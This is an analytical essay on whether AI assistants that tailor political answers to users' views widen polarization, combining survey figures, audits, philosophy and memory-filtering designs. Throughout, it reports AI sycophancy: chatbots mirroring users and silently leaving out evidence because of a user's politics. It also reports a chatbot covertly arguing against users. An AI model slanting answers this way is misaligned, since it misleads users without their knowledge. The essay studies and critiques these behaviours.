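Small effects could also accumulate over a decade. Affective polarization in the United States has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years, according to Cunningham. He estimates that social media's total effect could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would detect, because they were short, changed only part of what people saw and left their friends' feeds alone. If an experiment could miss an effect of 0.03, the total could be as large as 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, or a quarter to a half of the national increase. (Cunningham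 goes further and says the results are compatible with social media having caused all of it, which would require a multiplier of about 37.)

He doubts that the total is so large. Polarization was rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the increase since 2014 has been among people without internet access. Other countries also have social media but haven't become more polarized in the same way.

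The experiments don't show effects growing steadily with time. A week of less hostile posts warmed feelings toward the other party by about 2 points, while several months of Stray and colleagues' algorithms narrowed the gap between the parties by about 1.5 points. If each week had added as much as the first, the longer experiment should have found a change of 30 points or more. The two teams changed people's feeds in different ways, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that feelings adjust to a new feed fairly quickly and then level off. It is weaker evidence about changes that build on one another, as when an algorithm suggests an activist, the user follows him, and his posts lead her to other activists.

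## From single answers to a whole population

Experiments that altered Americans' social media feeds for months changed their feelings about the other party by a point or two, and often by no measurable amount. Assistants work differently from feeds, and in the closest equivalent experiment, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks rather than leaning toward them. An estimate for the whole public therefore has to combine separate measurements of how many people ask assistants these questions, how far the answers shift toward users' views, and how much a slanted answer changes a person's mind.

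### What carries over from feeds

A social media feed can only rank what somebody has already posted. If nobody has made the case for a $17 minimum wage to shelf stockers in a particular town, Facebook can't show it to a stocker who lives there, but an assistant can write it for her in seconds. An assistant can also slant information in smaller ways than a feed can, for example by moving an awkward study into a subordinate clause.

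Readers can discount a post when they know who wrote it. The stocker expects a union organiser and a restaurant owner to disagree about wages, and her feed may well include posts from both. An assistant always answers in the same even tone, and participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues thought the chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased. Other people can see a misleading post and may reply to it, but only the stocker sees what the assistant told her.

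These differences suggest that one tailored answer could influence a person more than one post in a feed could. However, assistants show little of the hostility found in feeds, and ranking hostile posts lower was one of the few feed changes that warmed people's feelings toward opponents. If tailored answers divide people, they will probably affect people's opinions and certainty more than their feelings toward opponents. An assistant also usually responds only when asked, while a feed can show someone hundreds of posts a day.

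Knowing about the user doesn't seem to make a chatbot much more persuasive. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that special training made chatbots up to 51 percent more convincing and certain prompts made them 27 percent more so, while personal information about the user helped much less. But those chatbots were using the information to try to persuade people. Tailoring answers without telling users changes which side gets the better argument, so it could push two users apart even if it made neither argument more persuasive.

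An assistant may also build on its own past effects, as a feed does, if it saves an opinion that its earlier answers encouraged.

### How many people ask

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for politics range from 8 percent to more than 40 percent, largely because pollsters ask different questions. The lowest comes from a mid-October survey of 5,273 adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, in which 8 percent said they were using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Tameez cites a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center that put AI use for election information at 40 percent.

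More people report using chatbots for politics when the question is broader. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 adults, 56 percent said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves up to 44 percent who do so at least occasionally. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found that in May only 15 percent of voters intended to seek political information from a chatbot. Britain's AI Security Institute found that 13 percent of eligible voters used one to research political issues around the 2024 general election.

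The share of adults who get news from chatbots depends heavily on whether those who rarely do so are counted. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that, on a single Pew question, 15 percent of adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes. Another 20 percent said they do so "rarely", and including them raises the total to 35 percent.

Use is growing, and the figure for the same question was 9 percent a year earlier. People may also leave out the AI summaries that appear above search results, which 77 percent of adults see at least sometimes (Eddy 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). On the other hand, about half of adults don't use chatbots at all (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Reasonable low and high estimates are 8 and 40 percent.

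### The arithmetic

Suppose a survey places people's opinions on a policy from 0 to 100, and the gap is the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican. A simple model of how much tailoring widens that gap is:

change in gap = 2 × share who ask × shift in slant × attitude change per unit of slant × share that persists

The 2 is there because Democrats and Republicans move in opposite directions. The model assumes that both parties are equally likely to ask and get equally large shifts.

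The best figure for the shift in slant comes from the Princeton audit, in which memory moved ChatGPT's answers about 0.08 points toward the user's party on a scale from −3 to +3. The audit's questions were about elections, so using this figure in the model also means assuming that answers about policy shift by the same amount.

The attitude change has to come from experiments with openly one-sided chatbots. Chatbots that campaigned for a candidate moved American voters nearly 4 points out of 100. To be a little generous, suppose that an answer at the end of the slant scale, 3 points from neutral, moves people 5 points. Each point of slant is then worth 5/3, or about 1.67 points of attitude. Suppose also that the whole change lasts. The results are:

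8 percent ask: 2 × 0.08 × 0.08 × 1.67 × 1 = 0.02 points

40 percent ask: 2 × 0.40 × 0.08 × 1.67 × 1 = 0.11 points

If the parties had been 40 points apart, they would now be 40.02 or 40.11 points apart. An ordinary poll couldn't detect a change this small. If it surveyed 1,000 people from each party and opinions had a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on the gap would be about 2.6 points.

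Even if every adult in the country asked, the gap would grow by only 0.27 points. The slant figure is uncertain, but not by enough to change the conclusion. The Princeton researchers' p-value is compatible with a true shift about twice as large, which would raise the higher estimate to roughly 0.2.

Two of the assumptions probably make the estimates too high. First, a tailored answer mostly tells people what they already think. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested campaigning chatbots during the 2024 US presidential race in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbots seemed to affect a candidate's supporters less than opponents. Second, the whole change is unlikely to last. If a third of it did, the estimates would fall to about 0.01 and 0.04 points.

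### If assistants mirrored their users

The estimate becomes much larger if real assistants behave as they did with the simulated partisans. Bisbee and colleagues reported that chatbots moved toward the user's view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They didn't measure this on the Princeton scale, so rerunning the estimate requires another assumption. If all of those conversations ended with the most slanted answer possible, 3 points toward the user, and the others had no slant, the average shift would be between 1.8 and 2.7 points.

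| Shift in slant toward the user | Growth in the gap if 8% ask | Growth in the gap if 40% ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (ChatGPT with memory on) | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 1.8 (simulated partisans, low) | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 2.7 (simulated partisans, high) | 0.7 | 3.6 |

Growth of 3.6 points would be a serious effect, and a large survey could detect it. It is close to a worst case for a single conversation, because a chatbot can move toward a user's view without going all the way to one end of the scale.

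The gap between the top and bottom rows still shows which input matters more. Multiplying the share who ask by five multiplies the result by five, but replacing the Princeton slant with the high figure for simulated partisans multiplies it by more than thirty. Another audit of real accounts would therefore improve the estimate more than another poll about chatbot use.

### Where the model could be wrong

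The model is linear, so a slant of 0.08 points has 0.08/3 of the effect of a slant of 3 points. The actual effect of such a small slant might be zero, or it might be larger than that, since people who don't notice a slant won't correct for it.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since Conlon and Schwardmann's flattering chatbot brought people closer together by mentioning opposing points. Even then, tailoring could do harm by making the answer less corrective than an untailored one.

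The model also includes only one answer per person. If someone asked 50 political questions a year and every answer moved her as much as the first, the higher estimate would grow from 0.11 points to more than 5 points. This is hard to believe, because the fiftieth answer would mostly repeat reasons she had already heard, and the eight weeks of covert argument barely moved opinions. But an assistant with memory could become more slanted over the year, and a calculation from a single audit leaves that out.

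The model leaves out conversations between people. In reality, the stocker may repeat what she has read to coworkers who never use an assistant, or her brother-in-law may tell her it is wrong. Applying the multiplier of 10 or 20 that Cunningham suggested for social media would raise the estimate to between 0.2 and about 2 points, but there is no particular reason to think it holds for assistants, since people share posts far more readily than private answers.

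A few people can also change a lot without moving the average much. If all the tailoring in the Princeton audit went to one user in five, the model would give the same national total, but even those users would move by only about two-thirds of a point.

### The Financial Times test

An assistant might still pull people together overall, even if tailoring pushes them apart, as the model assumes. Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times column *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* reports that every chatbot he tested nudged people away from extreme positions. Grok guided conversations toward the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek toward the centre-left. On average, the chatbots moderated hardliners on both sides, even when they had information about the user's politics. They also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections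 or vaccines and autism. The column appeared in March 2026 and drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026).

According to the online magazine UnHerd (2026), language models stood in for real users and discussed political subjects with each chatbot. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each simulated user's final position by weighting the original position at 80 percent and the chatbot's response at 20 percent.

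Suppose one user starts at 10 on a scale from 0 to 100 and another at 90. The chatbot leans a little toward each of them, with a response at 40 for the first and 60 for the second. Their new positions are:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84

The gap shrank from 80 points to 68 even though the chatbot tailored its answers. If it had given both users the same answer, at 50, they would have ended up at 18 and 82, a gap of 64. So the chatbot narrowed the gap by 12 points, 4 fewer than it would have without tailoring. Burn-Murdoch's result therefore doesn't contradict the audits that found tailoring, because he compared people before and after a conversation, while the Princeton researchers compared answers with and without memory.

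UnHerd objects mainly to the weights. Burn-Murdoch took them from a study of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people, and that study doesn't show that people in general move 20 percent of the way toward a chatbot's position. The magazine also doubts that one language model's response to another is good evidence of how people respond, since models tend to be agreeable. These are good reasons to question the size of the effect. Its complaint that he completely ignored sycophancy is less fair, because he reports that the result held after he accounted for it.

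A deeper problem is that the formula hardly allows for polarization. A weighted average always lies between the user's position and the chatbot's, so a user can become more extreme only if the chatbot is more extreme than she is. Real people can become more extreme in other ways. The stocker went from 60 to 96 percent sure after reading four studies that supported her view, and that could have happened even if the assistant had never expressed more confidence than she had.

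The scale may also mislead. From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on a British political blog, notes that the survey data seem to put most Americans left of centre, many of them at the far left end. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, the blogger concluded that this "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. If so, moving a user away from it would change their politics in a way that some people would welcome and others wouldn't, but it wouldn't make an extremist more moderate.

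The test suggests that chatbots' positions are usually milder than those of committed partisans. Experiments with real people give some support to the idea that this could moderate opinion. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports significant reductions in polarization in two randomized experiments with representative American samples, and Hruschka and Appel also found significant reductions in their experiments. But both projects were designed to reduce polarization, and a chatbot built for that purpose may not behave like one that people use to look something up.

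### One answer for everyone

If an assistant gave everyone the same answer, any slant in it would push the whole public the same way. Suppose the answer leans half a point to the left and 40 percent of people read it. With the same figures as before, the average opinion would move by 0.40 × 0.5 × 1.67, or about 0.33 points. That is three times as much as tailoring would widen the gap between the parties, and a survey of polarization would not detect it because both parties would have moved together.

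Such a slant can arise unintentionally. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes research on *latent bias*, a slant that models pick up in training, often from the training text. The researchers studied questions about historical events, which users might not think of as political.

Uniform opinion also makes mistakes harder to catch. If every assistant led with the same study, whether Dube's on fast-food jobs or the one by Clemens and colleagues, and it turned out to be wrong, most people would share the error and few would have a reason to look again. When people rely on different sources, someone is more likely to notice the mistake.

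The blog From Arse to Elbow quotes the economics writer Noah Smith, who expects language models to promote "homogenization and moderation of opinion", but it disagrees in part. In Burn-Murdoch's data, users stay spread across the political scale after talking to a chatbot, so the blogger thinks the greater danger is that unorthodox views will no longer be heard. Some of today's fringe opinions may turn out to be right, and a model that reflects current expert opinion will share its errors. This worry is plausible, but it applies more to opinions that lack good evidence today than to the minimum wage, on which respectable economists disagree.

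Tailoring is a poor way to counter uniformity of opinion. It preserves the opinions people already have but does little to help them find a third view or test the one they hold. Giving everyone the same answer also needn't make them agree. If the stocker and the shop owner both read about both studies, they can still disagree about how much a lost job matters.

The public may not get one answer anyway, because different companies' models answer differently. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a test of nearly 500 midterm races. When the models were told to name one candidate without hedging, Grok picked the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97 percent. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT almost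 never endorsed a candidate, which supports that reply.

Still, if Republicans came to prefer one assistant and Democrats another, the parties could get different answers even without tailoring. If each party's favourite leaned just 1 point toward that party, the gap in the model above would grow by 0.3 to 1.3 points, about twelve times the effect of ChatGPT's memory. Sorting on that scale seems unlikely for now. Gottfried and colleagues report that 44 percent of adults use ChatGPT and about a tenth or fewer use Grok.

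### What a survey of polarization would miss

All these estimates concern how far apart people's opinions are. If the stocker and the owner have read different studies, their next conversation about the minimum wage will be harder even if neither has changed their mind.

Tailoring answers can leave users on opposite sides with few or no facts in common. Suppose there are ten facts worth knowing about the minimum wage, five for a raise and five against, and an answer has room for four. If the assistant picks two at random from each side for each of two such users, they will have 1.6 facts in common on average. If it picks three from each user's own side and one from the other, the average falls to 1.2. If it picks all four from each user's own side, they will have none in common.

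The middle case would probably look acceptable to either user because it mentions the other side, but it removes a quarter of what the two users share. An assistant can also state the same fact with more confidence to some people than to others, as when ChatGPT hedged more about illegal voting with the conservative personas.

Whether assistants reduce shared knowledge overall depends on which sources they replace. In the Washington Post experiment, AI answers increased shared knowledge, at least as measured by topic. Two people who would otherwise have read different partisan websites might know more of the same facts after asking an assistant, even one that tailors its answers somewhat.

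People can also stop understanding their opponents' reasons. If the stocker doesn't know why business owners oppose a raise, she will have to invent a motive for them, and greed is an easy one. In time this could make her like them less, but a feeling thermometer would detect the harm only once it had, and perhaps not even then.

Researchers could measure both losses directly by testing whether people on each side know the same facts and can state the other side's case in terms its supporters would accept. An experiment by the economists Michael Thaler and Ze Wang comes close to doing this for factual beliefs. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *AI Memory, Confirmation Bias, and Polarization*, 1,000 Americans discussed Donald Trump's economic and trade policies with an AI interviewer, then predicted whether his approval ratings on those subjects would rise or fall. They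 had an incentive to predict correctly. For the predictions, some had no AI help, some could use an assistant that had access to their interview, and some could use one that didn't.

People's predictions can be checked against later approval ratings, so the experiment can test whether memory makes the predictions less accurate as well as whether it pushes them apart. It also records how confident people are. Other researchers could submit forecasts of the results until mid-November 2026.

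## The moral arguments for and against tailoring

Whether tailoring is right depends on more than how far it divides a population. If an assistant leaves half the evidence out of its answer to the stocker, she has grounds for complaint even if she never changes her mind. On the other hand, tailoring that helps a believer live by her faith may be justified even if it leaves the public slightly more divided.

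### Help that starts from the user's own values

Suppose a Catholic couple ask whether they may use in vitro fertilization (IVF), which their church teaches is wrong. A thoughtful friend would start from what the couple believe, and it is hard to see why an assistant shouldn't. An answer that covered only cost and success rates would leave their moral question unanswered, and one that told them to ignore the teaching would replace their values with someone else's. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists this respect for people's values among the main benefits of fitting a model to each user.

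It is hard to know what someone's values are. This couple said they were Catholic, but an assistant that inferred their religion from a surname would be guessing, and Catholics disagree about IVF. Kirk and colleagues warn against sorting people into categories without their consent. People also revise their values. Gârbacea (2026) argues for personalization in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, but worries that a system could satisfy people's current values so well that they never consider any others. The couple can fairly expect an answer that starts from their faith, but the answer needn't hide that Catholics disagree about IVF.

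### Whose outlook a single answer reflects

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer still reflects some people's preferences. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), an earlier paper by Kirk's team, describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which models are fitted to the tastes of a few people whom users don't know. In one early OpenAI project, five contractors supplied half of the human feedback, and in an Anthropic project about 20 workers supplied 80 percent.

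Hiring more raters wouldn't fully solve this. Gârbacea invokes a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining people's rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She concedes that the theorem doesn't transfer directly to the way companies train models, but thinks its lesson does, which is that no way of combining preferences is neutral between values. A small example shows the problem. Three raters rank three answers about the minimum wage:

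| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Balanced | No |
| Ben | Balanced | No | Yes |
| Carla | No | Yes | Balanced |

Two of the three raters prefer "yes" to the balanced answer, two prefer the balanced answer to "no", and two prefer "no" to "yes". A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its ranking must contradict the majority on at least one of these comparisons.

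But a company doesn't have to pick a verdict for everyone. An answer that sets out both sides of the minimum wage debate imposes much less on users than a "yes" or a "no", though somebody still decides which sides to include. Gârbacea's claim that personalization helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off is convincing for her own examples, which are mostly about style, such as whether a user wants formal notation or an analogy. It is less convincing in politics, because the stocker's beliefs affect her vote and her vote affects the shop owner. Tailoring also doesn't remove the company's outlook, since the company still decides which facts about a user matter and how far to adapt to them.

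### More useful advice

Advice that ignores a person's commitments is often bad. A woman who asks whether to move her father into a care home needs an answer that accounts for both the fees and what she believes she owes him.

How far this supports political tailoring depends on what makes the advice useful. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between adapting to information about a user, to her style preferences, and to her values or ideology. The shop owner benefits when an assistant takes account of his payroll and his preference for tables, and it can do both without adopting his politics. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 percent for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks, but LaMP doesn't measure whether personalization helps anyone vote more wisely.

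### Bounded personalization

Few defenders of personalization want it without limits. Gârbacea defends *bounded personalization*, which lets an assistant adapt freely where this mainly affects the user, as with tone and level of detail. In her view, factual accuracy and safety must be the same for everyone, because mistakes there can harm other people. She would allow personalization on value-laden subjects only if users can see, control and contest it, and if safeguards keep it from reinforcing biased or harmful patterns. Contested political questions, such as those about the minimum wage, are value-laden, so she doesn't defend tailoring answers to them without telling the user.

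Her boundary is least clear in the hardest cases. In one passage she groups emphasis with style and tone as things that mainly affect the user. But if an assistant leads with Dube's study for one voter and the study by Clemens and colleagues for another, it may change what each believes about other people's jobs. A rule requiring accuracy wouldn't prevent this, since every sentence in both answers could be true. She also requires that users keep encountering diverse viewpoints, which would prevent the worst of these effects.

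Kirk and colleagues propose three layers of limits on personalization. The law forbids some content, companies add their own restrictions, and users may adapt whatever is left. They suggest that philosophers with very different views could accept personalization under some condition. Mill, for example, could accept it if it harms nobody else, and Rawls if it doesn't threaten a stable society. Most political argument is legal, however, so companies would set the limits on it. One company might allow a far-left or far-right assistant, and another only centrist ones. The proposal therefore doesn't resolve the objection that companies shouldn't impose their outlook on users.

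### Knowing only one side

The best-known argument against one-sided answers comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who wrote in *On Liberty* (1859), "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill thought that three-quarters of the case for any disputed moral or political opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to support a rival one, whereas a geometry student can learn just the proof because there is no opposing argument. If the stocker has read only Dube, she can't explain away the study by Clemens and colleagues. By Mill's standard, she then has no grounds for preferring either conclusion, even if Dube is right.

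Nobody has time to do this for every question. Mill considers a similar objection, that ordinary people can trust experts to have answered the critics. He replies that we can't know the experts' answers are good unless critics are free to say why they aren't. He adds that Protestants, who hold each person responsible for choosing a religion, can't leave that choice to their teachers. Voters are in much the same position, although a voter who studies even a tenth of the questions she votes on is probably doing well.

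Mill also asks for more than an untailored answer would usually provide. He thought people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not from their own teachers. A polite summary of what "critics argue" would fail this test for every user. He wished for some "contrivance" that would press the difficulties of a question on a learner as hard as a real opponent would. An assistant could do that, and do it better if it knew the user's reasons and aimed its objections at them. Mill's argument therefore counts against tailoring that confirms a user's view but may support tailoring that challenges it.

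### Encounters nobody chose

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more concerned with what citizens need to govern themselves together. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Internet*, he thinks democracy requires "unchosen" encounters with diverse ideas, including unwelcome ones, and media experiences that people share across their differences. City parks and general-interest newspapers used to provide these. The magazine also reports that when he compared judges' votes, the split between Democratic and Republican appointees was 10 percent on panels that mixed the two and 30 percent on panels with appointees of only one party.

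Unlike a newspaper, an assistant has no front page that all its readers see, so if it gives the stocker and the owner different evidence, neither will come across what the other has read.

One writer who replied to Sunstein in Boston Review doubts that shared information matters as much as Sunstein thinks. The writer had joined a local Democratic club because of an email newsletter, but expected to become more involved only after going to a meeting, since a newsletter can't persuade people the way a handshake can. The evidence about judges fits this reply fairly well, because judges on a mixed panel have to decide cases with colleagues who disagree with them, which is very different from reading the same article that a stranger reads.

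Sunstein is also more cautious than some of his followers. In a Harvard Gazette interview, he declined to say that people have become more isolated from diverse opinions, though he said that many like to isolate themselves. An untailored assistant would give users few encounters they hadn't chosen, because they would still pick the subject. But it could give people some shared facts on the subjects they ask about, which will matter more if assistants replace newspapers.

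### Tailoring that the user would have liked

On one view, silent tailoring is objectionable even if the stocker would say, if asked, that she was happy to get slanted answers, because it affects her beliefs without giving her a chance to judge it. She can assess the arguments she reads, but not how the assistant selected them if she doesn't know that it selected them. Hall makes the related point in Free Systems that people who ask political questions may be ambivalent, angry or testing boundaries, so an assistant that guesses what they want to hear will drift toward agreement.

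A defender of tailoring could reply that every adviser tailors what they say without announcing it. Friends choose their words and leave things out, and an assistant that disclosed every such choice would be unreadable. Gârbacea goes further and says that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority is also manipulation, through homogenization. That stretches the meaning of "manipulation", though uniform answers do risk making people's opinions more uniform. Uniform answers are also more open to public criticism because anyone can read them, whereas only the user who asked sees a tailored answer.

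The point about friends is fair, though, and it suggests that secrecy alone isn't the problem. It helps to ask how the user would react if she found out. The stocker probably wouldn't mind learning that the assistant had used shorter sentences for her. But if she learned that it had left out a study because of her politics, she would have to reconsider what she thought she knew about the minimum wage, however much she had liked the answer.

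### Taking a moral view from an assistant

Political questions are usually about rules that everyone must live under, but many moral questions are about what one person should do, and these raise a separate problem. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) imagines someone wondering whether it is permissible to eat meat. She can reasonably take a friend's word that animals suffer, but it seems odd for her to take the friend's word that eating them is wrong and think no further about it. Hills calls a verdict like this, given without reasons, *pure moral testimony*.

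Hills argues that someone who merely accepts a verdict may know that it is true but lacks *moral understanding*, which consists of six abilities. Suppose that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes. A person who understands this can follow the explanation and give it in her own words. She can reason from the suffering to the conclusion, and from the conclusion back to the suffering. She can also reason in both directions about similar cases, such as eggs from caged hens. Hills argues that without this understanding, even a right action lacks moral worth. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

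Other philosophers doubt that borrowing a moral view is so bad. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, grants that borrowing one is often less than ideal but denies that people would understand more if they ignored reliable advice. Hills accepts that some people judge so poorly that they should do as a wiser person tells them. She also discusses the philosopher Paulina Sliwa's objection that nobody can expect to find a reliable authority on meat-eating because it is controversial, and that this is equally true of any other controversial question.

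If Sliwa is right, the stocker shouldn't take an assistant's word on California's fast-food jobs either. So on contested questions, taking a factual claim on trust is more like taking a moral view on trust than it first appears. Trusting an assistant on a moral view still seems to have a further drawback. The stocker could make good use of a correct job estimate without knowing how Dube arrived at it, but someone who accepts that eating meat is wrong without knowing why won't know whether eating eggs is wrong too.

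An assistant could give reasons along with its verdict. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues that testimony can convey understanding if listeners also draw on their own knowledge. Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* suggests a limit, because she thinks moral understanding also depends on first-hand experience. Someone who has cared for a dying parent may understand something that no explanation would have taught her.

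People may not weigh an assistant's reasons, either. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 663 people in Britain everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or online for $300. A chatbot recommended the selfish option. The bare recommendation moved people toward that option by about 0.2 standard deviations, and adding sensible reasons made it no more persuasive. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient, moved people about as far away from it. The researchers conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from good reasons, and participants already knew why someone might prefer $300 to $200. Still, the results suggest that people can read an assistant's reasons without using them.

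In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) prefer assistants that ask questions and help people see a moral point for themselves. They compare this to pointing at the window instead of telling someone it's raining.

### Hearing one's own view back

When an assistant echoes a user's moral view, the user isn't deferring to anyone. She formed the view herself, perhaps for good reasons, so Hills's objection hardly applies. In this respect, echoing her view is better than giving her one to adopt on the assistant's word.

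An answer tailored to a user's moral views is worse evidence than an independent opinion, which could correct her if she is wrong. Suppose that moral questions have right answers, and that a woman is 60 percent sure it would be right to move her elderly father into a care home. She asks a friend who doesn't know her view and gets such questions right 70 percent of the time. If the friend says yes, she should become about 78 percent sure. An assistant that would have agreed with her either way gives her no new evidence, so she should stay at 60 percent. If she treats its agreement like the friend's, she will become 78 percent sure without good reason.

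An assistant's agreement may also make her feel that she has consulted someone, so she stops thinking when a friend would have asked what her father wants. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who got agreeable advice about their own conflicts became surer they were right and less willing to make amends. For someone who asks because she is unsure, hearing her own view repeated is therefore probably worse than adopting the assistant's. Agreement does less harm to someone who has already thought the question through and wants help acting on her decision.

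### Three distinctions and three cases

Whether tailoring is acceptable depends a good deal on whether the user requested it. A campaign volunteer who asks for the best case for a $17 minimum wage knows that she is getting one side and can allow for that. If the assistant slants an answer without telling her, she can't. Proposals for menus of labelled viewpoints also rely on users knowing which side they are getting.

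It also matters whether the assistant reasons from the user's values or confirms her beliefs about facts. It can honestly tell the stocker that a raise has a lot in its favor if she cares most about the lowest-paid workers who keep their jobs, but it would be dishonest to tell her that job losses are negligible because she wants them to be.

Finally, when a person makes a private decision, such as what to eat, she bears most of the harm from one-sided advice, so she has a strong claim to get advice on her own terms. Mill's and Sunstein's arguments are stronger when she decides how to vote, because most of the harm then falls on other people.

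The Catholic couple's case is fairly easy. They asked for an answer from within their faith, and their question is about values. The assistant should reason from Catholic teaching and give them the same IVF success rates it would give anyone else. The only doubt is whether the decision is private, since their church objects to IVF partly for the sake of the embryos. People can disagree about who else the decision affects, and the assistant shouldn't pretend this is settled.

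Now suppose the sandwich shop owner asks how to vote on a ballot measure that would raise his state's minimum wage to $17. The assistant remembers his payroll and, without saying so, gives him only studies that found job losses. He didn't ask for this selection, it concerns facts, and his vote will help set other people's wages. All three distinctions count against tailoring here, and so does Gârbacea's bounded personalization. The assistant can still tell him what the measure would do to his payroll if it also tells him what workers would gain and gives him evidence from both sides.

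In the last and harder case, a woman who has asked her assistant for vegetarian recipes for two years asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. The assistant should give her the main arguments on both sides, or ask whether she wants to reason from her present view or test it. Starting from animal suffering might seem considerate, since the question is about values and mostly about her own dinner, but she didn't ask for a vegetarian's answer, and her recipes don't show why she avoids meat. She may do it for her health or to please her partner, or she may be asking because she has begun to have doubts.

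## Adapting style while holding substance fixed

An assistant that adapted only the style of its answers could give the stocker and the shop owner replies that suit each of them but present the same evidence. That would keep much of what defenders of personalization want and avoid most of what critics object to. But it is harder to build than it sounds, because information about a user tends to affect the substance of a model's answer as well as its style.

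### What may vary and what may not

Under this design, the style of an answer may change with the user, but its substance may not.

The weight an answer gives each consideration is the easiest part of its substance to change by accident. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two sentences about a politician's speech that state the same facts but give different impressions. One says the speech was well received but contained controversial claims, and the other says it contained controversial claims but was well received.

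*PersonaFactory* (2026), a paper on synthetic user personas, includes a prompt that shows what a written style policy might look like. The prompt has settings for register, structure, density, warmth, explanation, jargon, certainty and emoji. It requires the model to keep every fact and number the answer needs, whatever the style, and to put correctness before style.

An assistant can adapt most aspects of style to the user without harm, but on a contested question it should keep its level of certainty the same, because certainty is part of the substance. If a stocker reads that a wage increase "eliminates few jobs" and a store owner reads that it "may eliminate few jobs", they have received different claims.

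### Withholding political memories

The most direct method is to withhold memories of a user's politics from the model when a question is contested. Stored profiles are a good place to start because, according to MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, a condensed user profile increased agreement more than anything else Jain and colleagues gave the models.

Removing every memory to hold substance fixed also discards useful ones. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested a gate that treats each memory separately. A classifier labels the memory as a belief, a preference, a fact about the user or unclear, and the question as objective or personal. A fixed table then determines whether the system keeps the memory, drops it or rewrites it with a warning, for example that it records a belief rather than an established fact.

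Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 44 percent on a memory benchmark with the gate and 14 percent with no memories, since some of the tasks require stored information about the user. The gate also reduced sycophancy on factual questions. But when a memory conflicted with the evidence, Llama's answers still followed the memory most of the time, and the gate wasn't clearly better than adding a warning to every memory.

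A political version of this gate would need another label, because "Should the minimum wage go up?" is neither an objective question nor a purely personal one. The gate keeps a memory when the classification is uncertain, but for contested questions, dropping the memory would be the safer default.

A company also has to check that its system isn't passing by forgetting everything. *PersistBench* includes 100 tests in which the model should use what it remembers and 200 in which the user's stored beliefs shouldn't affect the answer. The median model failed 97 percent of those 200. The researchers had searched for examples that cause failures, so that rate doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

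Even a perfect memory filter would leave some tailoring. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that filtering memories reduced sycophancy to slightly above the model's level without memory, and the remaining sycophancy came from the model's own tendency to agree.

The wording of a question can also reveal the user's side. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on political topics in three countries, replacing contested terms while keeping the question the same. The new wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and 4.2 percent for closed ones.

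### Asking the model to ignore what it knows

A company could instead leave the memories in place and ask the model to judge whether they matter. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* as part of PRISK, an evaluation of 13 models. Each model answered questions with no information about the user, with a profile, with retrieved memories, and with both. PRISK scores the answers on three scales from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

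The first scale measures irrelevant personalization, meaning the use of personal details that aren't needed to answer the question. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained economic output to a retired police officer by comparing it to crime statistics. A score of 100 means a judge model found no irrelevant personalization.

The second measures preference narrowing. The researchers list the options that would be useful to a particular person, and the score is the percentage of them that the model mentions. If it mentions 6 of 13, the score is 46.

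The third measures sycophantic bias. A judge compares the personalized answer with a general one and rates how far it has drifted toward the user's preferences, on a scale where 100 means no drift.

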